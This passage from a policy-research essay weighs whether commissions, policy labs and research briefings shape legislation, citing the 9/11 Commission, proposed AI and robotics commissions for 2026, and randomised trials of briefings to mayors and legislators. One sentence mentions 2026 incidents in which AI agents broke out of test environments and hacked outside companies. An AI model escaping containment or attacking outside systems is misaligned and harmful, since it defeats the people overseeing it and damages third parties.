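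None of these studies concerns technology law. A study modeled on the autism research could record which states had appointed an AI task force, what it recommended and what the legislature then enacted. It would also need to record which AI bills existed before the task force met, since most of the subjects of California's 2025 law came from a bill the governor had already vetoed.

### The 9/11 Commission and the Markle task force

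In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026), a former chief executive of the Markle Foundation, uses the 9/11 Commission as a precedent for AI. She claims that a Markle task force gave that commission a head start. Markle convened the task force in April 2002, before the official commission existed. Within six months the task force had a plan for intelligence agencies to share information more freely while protecting civil liberties. According to Baird, agencies began to carry out the plan, the 9/11 Commission included it in its findings, and it "became law in the new Congress".

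The central claim holds up. The 9/11 Commission's report of July 2004 recommended a "trusted information network" and credited the Markle task force with developing the idea. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which President Bush signed that December, required the President to create an "information sharing environment" with a decentralised design much like the one the task force had proposed. The commission's executive director, Philip Zelikow, had also directed the task force, and he carried ideas from one body to the next, as Michael Kirby did with the OECD's privacy guidelines.

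Two details are less accurate. The commission wrote that officials had discussed the task force's report widely but had not put it into action, which is hard to reconcile with Baird's account of agencies adopting it. Also, the outgoing Congress passed the law, not a new one.

The commission would probably have recommended more sharing anyway, since it found that failures to share information had helped the plot go undetected. The task force more likely contributed the design. It also needed a catastrophe, and a more authoritative body to adopt its plan, before Congress acted. Private bodies such as the workforce commission of 2026 may need similar circumstances.

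The 9/11 Commission had advantages that are difficult to copy. Its five Republicans and five Democrats had all held public office but were out of office at the time. Former senator Slade Gorton recalled that members became closer to each other than to people outside and chose not to write dissents that would weaken the report. President Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees at first opposed its proposals, but public support changed the outcome. After the commission closed, its members used private money to publish report cards on the government's progress.

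Amy Zegart, among other critics, argues that its reforms accomplished little. One result was a board to protect privacy and civil liberties, which a reviewer in 2012 called "virtually invisible" under both Bush and Obama.

### The 2026 proposals for AI and robotics

Baird wants Congress to create a commission that would issue a first report within six months, so that a new Congress could begin legislating by spring 2027. Its members would include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. She also wants some measures at once, including government safety reviews.

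The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank where Baird is now a senior fellow, proposed a different body a month later. Its paper, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), calls for a temporary committee of sitting members from both chambers to deal with AI systems that automate AI research. In June, Senators Dave McCormick, Todd Young and John Hickenlooper introduced a bill for a commission on robotics, according to Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan robotics bill to develop U.S. leadership strategy* (2026). The commission would deliver an interim report after one year and a final one after two.

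Tama's three main predictors give a mixed forecast for these proposals:

| Proposal | Response to a disaster or scandal? | Creator | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baird's AI commission | Arguable | Congress | Broad: the government's role, developers' and deployers' duties, information sharing, and agreements with other countries, including China |
| Joint select committee | Arguable | Congress | Narrow: automated AI research |
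| Robotics commission | No | Congress | Broad: competitiveness, workforce, supply chains and foreign policies |

Whether the first two count as crisis bodies matters a lot, because Tama found that the historical rate of full adoption is 56 percent for crisis bodies and 31 percent for others. Baird compares the present to the aftermath of September 11 because AI companies themselves are warning of catastrophe. Warnings don't meet Tama's definition of a crisis, but the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked outside companies might. Those incidents have not yet put Congress under as much pressure as it faced in 2001.

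Of Baird's two precedents, the 9/11 Commission had the highest impact score of the 51. The Aspin-Brown Commission, the post-Cold War review on which she served, scored below the median. Harold Brown, who became its chairman after Les Aspin died, told Tama that it had not made "a big push" for its proposals. Neither commission finished within six months, and the 9/11 Commission took more than a year and a half.

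Six months may still be possible, since an official review of the 2012 attack on the American mission in Benghazi took three months. But Mark Montgomery, who directed the Solarium commission, said that a "shocking number" of commissions spend 12 to 18 months on tasks such as hiring staff and finding offices, which should take two months. Baird's commission would also have to wait for Congress to pass a law and for party leaders to choose members. A president could appoint one faster, but it would be less independent of the administration whose AI policy it was judging.

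The joint select committee would have a narrower subject, and its members could take its proposals straight to their colleagues. But earlier panels with sitting legislators had discouraging results. The 2018 joint committee on budget reform, whose 16 members were split equally between the chambers and the parties (Brookings 2018), failed to agree on a bill, as did a joint committee on the deficit in 2011. Twelve of the 18 members of Obama's 2010 fiscal commission were in Congress, and only 11 of the 18 backed its plan. Tama thinks former legislators would have served the commission better.

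The Solarium commission's staff drew the opposite lesson and recommend appointing members of Congress who chair key committees. Both may be right, since sitting members helped on cybersecurity, where the parties had no fixed positions, but were a handicap on taxes and spending, where every member had a public record to defend. Congress also tends to give joint committees its hardest disputes, which makes the committees look worse. Whether sitting members would help on AI may depend on which of these subjects it now resembles. By Baird's own account, Congress and the President are far from agreement on the government's role.

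The robotics commission has the weakest prospects on all three of Tama's predictors. But it would probably meet less resistance than a commission that proposed safety duties, because its subject mostly involves helping an industry. Many of its small recommendations could be adopted and the expensive ones ignored, as happened with the 2018 commission on AI.

### From national security to consumer products

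Tama acknowledges that commissions on domestic subjects have a harder task. Reforms of the intelligence agencies rarely affect most people directly, while domestic reforms can change their standard of living and so provoke more opposition. The reforms in his sample also differ from AI regulation. His later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, notes that changes inspired by commissions often centralise policymaking, which also helps presidents control agencies. Regulating AI companies would impose costs on private firms that can lobby, sue and fund campaigns.

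The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009, is a closer comparison. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, chose it and the 9/11 Commission as possible models for investigating the Capitol attack. The financial commission investigated a severe crisis and an industry under suspicion, and it could issue subpoenas. Yet Congress passed its main reform of financial regulation, the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010, six months before the commission reported. Only the six members whom Democrats had appointed endorsed the report. Legislators under enough pressure may not wait for a commission, especially on a subject their own committees already know well.

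The autism study is closer still in one respect, because it concerns a law that makes companies pay for something. It suggests that a public body can help advocates against an industry, but also that an industry can stop the body from forming. AI companies are less united than the insurers were. Anthropic supported California's 2025 law while business groups opposed it, and Baird reports that leaders of the major developers now want regulation. A divided industry might let a commission form and even reach agreement, but companies that welcome a commission may still oppose specific duties once they appear in a bill.

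Tama's averages are a reasonable starting point for measures that organise the government's own AI work, such as a testing office or a system for sharing incident reports. For binding duties on companies, 31 percent is probably too high, because his sample contains few commissions that faced comparable opponents.

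## Policy labs and research briefings tested in trials

Advice to individual legislators and mayors is easier to study than the work of commissions, because researchers can randomly choose which offices get a briefing. Much of this advice comes from policy labs.

### What policy labs do

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a Pennsylvania State University programme, is better documented than any technology lab, although it deals with child and family policy. According to *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021), a policy associate asks a congressional office what it is working on and what evidence it needs. The programme then matches the office with a few academics it has trained in how Congress works and in lobbying rules. The academics answer questions, write briefs, speak at briefings and hearings, and review or supply wording for bills.

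*Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten congressional offices made 79 requests in a pilot. *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* lists the most common as reviewing ways to prevent a problem (37 percent) and summarising evidence on its causes (23 percent). The Doris Duke Charitable Trusts supported the pilot. The William T. Grant Foundation, a federal health institute and the university paid for the later trial in Congress.

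Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy does similar work on AI. Its State AI Policy Forum, which first met on September 26, 2025, holds invitation-only sessions for state legislators and their staff. Participants may share what they hear but not identify the speaker, and a committee of legislators guides the choice of topics. *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025) presents the forum as a neutral place for legislators who otherwise hear mainly from industry lobbyists and advocacy groups, but it does not name a funder, which readers would need to know to judge that neutrality.

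Other programmes place experts in policymakers' offices. Wagstaff (2026), a machine learning researcher who had worked on Mars rovers at NASA, went to Washington on a science policy fellowship and advised Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona on AI in 2023 and 2024. An adviser inside the office can answer questions while staff are still negotiating a clause that an outside lab may hear about too late.

Government labs can also let companies try a product under relaxed rules before legislators decide how to regulate it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Policy Global Stakes Local Governance*, Margaret Woolley Busse, the head of Utah's commerce department, co-founded the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office can agree to reduce a company's penalties while the company tests a product. Its first subject was mental health chatbots, and in 2025 the legislature passed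 a law on them. But the legislature had created the office, so it may have been ready to act on chatbots without the office's work.

### Evaluations by outsiders

Independent evaluations of policy labs are scarce, and apparently nobody had published one of the Princeton forum or the Utah office by early December 2026. The nearest equivalent concerns the California Health Benefits Review Program, a university-run unit that analyses health insurance bills for the state legislature. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, the legislators interviewed unanimously rated creating and expanding such agencies as the most useful and feasible way to get more evidence into policy. One wished that "our bill ideas were driven by evidence instead of lobbyists".

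These interviews show that legislators value the service, but not that it has changed any law. Legislators who agree to discuss research evidence may like such evidence more than their colleagues do. Randomised trials give better evidence of effects, although the people who designed a programme often run its trial.

### A trial with Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on whether research findings change what governments do. It took place in late 2016 at a training convention in Brasília for newly elected and re-elected mayors. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 municipalities with between 5,000 and 100,000 inhabitants and invited their mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. They did not invite the other 937 mayors. The presenter summarised studies in which such letters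 had increased payment, and gave each mayor a short brief to take home.

Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent reminders. The interviewers did not know whom the researchers had invited, and they reached at least one official in 81 percent of the municipalities. In the uninvited group, 32 percent of the officials who answered said their municipality sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points.

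The files of a single municipality might not show a historian whether the session led it to send reminder letters, even if the mayor attended in 2016, the municipality was sending letters in 2018, and the mayor sincerely credits the session. About a third of municipalities sent reminders without any invitation. If the mayors who attended were otherwise like the uninvited ones, then of every 100 municipalities whose mayors attended, 32 would have sent reminders anyway and about 10 did so because of the session. A historian who credited the session in every one of those that sent reminders would be wrong about three times out of four.

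Mayors chose whether to attend, so comparing those who went with those who stayed away would not solve the problem. College-educated mayors were 15 percentage points more likely to attend than others. The invitation also advertised a session on raising local revenue, so mayors already determined to raise more tax had an extra reason to go.

Drawing lots solves this problem because determined mayors should be about equally common in the invited and uninvited groups. The researchers therefore compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not. Their results imply that invitations raised adoption by about 4 points. Only 38 percent of the invited mayors attended, so if the invitation worked only through attendance, that 38 percent must account for the whole difference:

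4 points ÷ 0.38 ≈ 10 points for each mayor who attended

The assumption is not quite true, because the researchers later emailed the brief to invited mayors who had not come, though few of them opened the link.

Even with randomisation, the estimate is subject to chance. Its standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between zero and about 21 points. The trial also doesn't fully show why adoption rose. Some mayors may just have learned that reminder letters existed, and a plain recommendation without any research might have worked as well. But the session did not increase the use of financial incentives for paying tax, so it seems to have done more than remind mayors that tax matters.

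Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that is cheap, not obviously controversial, and easy for a Brazilian mayor to adopt without much help. Their result is therefore probably close to the best a short briefing can achieve. A proposal to make companies pay for safety tests would meet much more resistance.

In a separate experiment, the same researchers offered 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, the results of studies on early childhood programmes. The officials could buy the results with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They gave more weight to larger studies, but about a quarter of them did not change their beliefs.

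### Research language in congressional bills

Crowley and colleagues tested the Penn State programme on 96 congressional offices, starting in 2019. Randomly chosen offices worked with the matched academics, while the others received publicly available research material. The researchers read the bills that the offices introduced over the next six months, looking for references to research.

The 96 offices introduced 405 bills on children and families in that time, and 108 of them contained research language. Crowley and colleagues report that treated offices were 23 percent more likely than control offices to introduce at least one such bill. The two groups were equally likely to introduce a bill on children and families, so the programme seems to have changed the content of the bills more than whether offices introduced them. Treated offices also valued research 7 percent more for understanding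 an issue, but they did not value it more for deciding on a particular policy or arguing about one.

The outcome is easy to achieve because a bill counted if it cited findings or called for a study. Ordering studies was the easiest part of the Solarium commission's advice for Congress to accept. The Data Foundation, using a broader search than the trial's, found terms related to evidence in 51 percent of bills filed in the 2023–2024 Congress. The trial covered bills that offices introduced, not laws that Congress passed.

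Penn State's *Evidence use in child welfare policy tied to legislative success across states* reports a link between evidence in state child welfare bills and their passage. But the evidence was not randomly assigned, and experienced sponsors with good staff may be more likely both to cite research and to get their bills passed. In that case, adding a citation to a weak sponsor's bill would do little to help it pass.

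### Who delivers the information

A trial in California tested whether it matters where a lobbyist meets a legislator. In *Social Lobbying*, Grose and colleagues (2022) worked with a lobbying firm that randomly divided the state's legislators into three groups. Its lobbyist asked to meet one group in their Capitol offices and another in a restaurant, and did not contact the third. At each meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or a staff member to support a policy and to say so on social media.

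Legislators whom the lobbyist met socially backed the policy publicly over 25 points more often than those in either of the other groups, according to *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' own summary in Good Authority. The effect was weakest among legislators whose views were far from the interest group's, which fits the information subsidy theory. Private convenings often include dinners, so some of their influence could come from the setting rather than the evidence.

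California has 120 legislators, so each group had only about 40. The outcome was a social media post, which takes much less commitment than a vote and might be little more than a favour to a host the legislator liked. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because a later paper by other researchers reports it as 12 points. The two figures may count different groups of legislators.

That later paper, *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), reports four trials in two other states between 2016 and 2018. Three lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators factual briefings about bills. Legislators showed support by cosponsoring a bill in the Southern state and by posting on Twitter in the Northern state. The table gives the share of cases in which they did so.

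| Trial | Form of briefing | No briefing | Briefing from lobbyist | Same briefing from legislative staffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016, 16 veterans' bills | Meeting in the legislator's office | 16.3% | 13.5% | 26.7% |
| Northern state, 2016, two education budget items | Email | 2.9% | 1.4% | Not tested |
| Northern state, 2017, the same two items | Email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% | Not tested |
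| Northern state, 2018, student aid | Email | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

None of the lobbyists' briefings had a detectable effect. But in the Southern state, a nonpartisan staffer from the legislature's veterans' caucus gave other legislators the same information, and support was about 10 points higher than without a briefing. Part of that difference came from which bills the staffer happened to present, and after Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect was about 4 points. In an earlier trial, briefings by the same staffer increased cosponsorship by about 5 points. Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), studied how such staff briefings help legislators take positions.

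The low support in the Northern state limits what its three trials can show. Legislators there may have thought a tweet about a budget item was pointless, no matter who asked for it. The Southern comparison is more informative because the bills and briefings were the same and only the messenger differed. It suggests that legislators discount information from people with a cause, even when the lobbyist is a disabled veteran arguing for veterans, as in that trial.

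Independence is a practical advantage for a policy lab, because a lab that legislators see as speaking for a funder could lose most of its effect even if its research is accurate. Rutgers (2024) describes a project to test whether legislators with scientific training could carry research to their colleagues, on the theory that insiders are the most influential messengers.

### Emails about AI and COVID-19

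The main trial on AI policy, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), measured attention by whether a legislator's office clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar. In late 2021, working with a think tank, two researchers who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Some messages gave expert information about AI, some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of a man after a facial recognition error, and the control message only described the think tank.

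Expert information increased engagement by 28 percent over the control message and stories increased it by 34 percent, but the difference between the two is too small to show that either worked better. These are relative increases, so if 10 of every 100 offices had responded to the control message, about 13 would have responded to the expert one. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about economic competition, and *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that this held in both parties.

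Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, which is encouraging for labs that want to reach newcomers. But legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more, which fits poorly with the information subsidy theory. The trial measured interest, not bills, so it does not refute the theory, but it suggests that legislators with few staff may also lack the time to accept help.

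A much longer campaign of emails changed what legislators said in public. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers sent up to 75 short research summaries each to 3,034 state legislators on health committees and their staff, and none to 1,016 others. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, found that those sent the summaries wrote 24 percent more social media posts about the pandemic that contained research language. They wrote 67 percent more posts with technical terms, but 31 percent fewer about producing or sharing new knowledge. The team identified research language by searching for set phrases, so posts that misused a study would also have counted. Several members of the team had worked on the trial in Congress.

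*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) reports another email trial, on childhood trauma and behavioural health. This trial also measured whether legislators engaged with the material, not what they did about it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a 2026 Harvard event on extinction risk from AI. Among the people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk after the event, and none lowered it. The audience had chosen to come, and some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. Without a similar group that answered the same questions twice but missed the event, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments. The survey also had no follow-up months later, unlike the Brazilian researchers' study.

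### Why a briefing is not a small commission

A mayor can order reminder letters, but a legislator who likes a proposal still has to get it enacted, and more cosponsors may not change the outcome. In the Southern state's trial, nine of the 16 bills had become law by the end of the session. The trial could not show whether added cosponsors made a difference, because for each bill some legislators received a briefing and others did not, which left no bills without briefings for comparison.

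Commissions also work partly through means that none of these trials tested, such as bipartisan reports and the press coverage they get, which reach the whole legislature at once. Researchers could send a summary of a commission's report to a random half of Congress, but they would measure only the effect of the summary, because the other half would have heard of the report too.

The trials also differ from technology law in their subjects, which were mostly reminders, research on children, benefits for veterans and money for colleges. Few of these had a well-funded opponent. A briefing that persuades a legislator to support benefits for veterans may do nothing for a bill that AI companies oppose. Even in the Purdue trial, legislators were asked only to learn about AI, not to vote for a rule.

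Randomising whole states would come closer to measuring effects on laws. *Testing Strategies to Improve Substance Misuse Prevention Research Use* describes a registered trial of Penn State's programme in 30 states. Researchers could use the same design for a lab that advises on AI, choosing at random which legislatures receive its help first and then comparing the statutes passed by the two groups. But with 15 states in each group, only a large effect would be detectable. If eight of the assisted states and five of the others passed a law, the difference could easily be due to chance.
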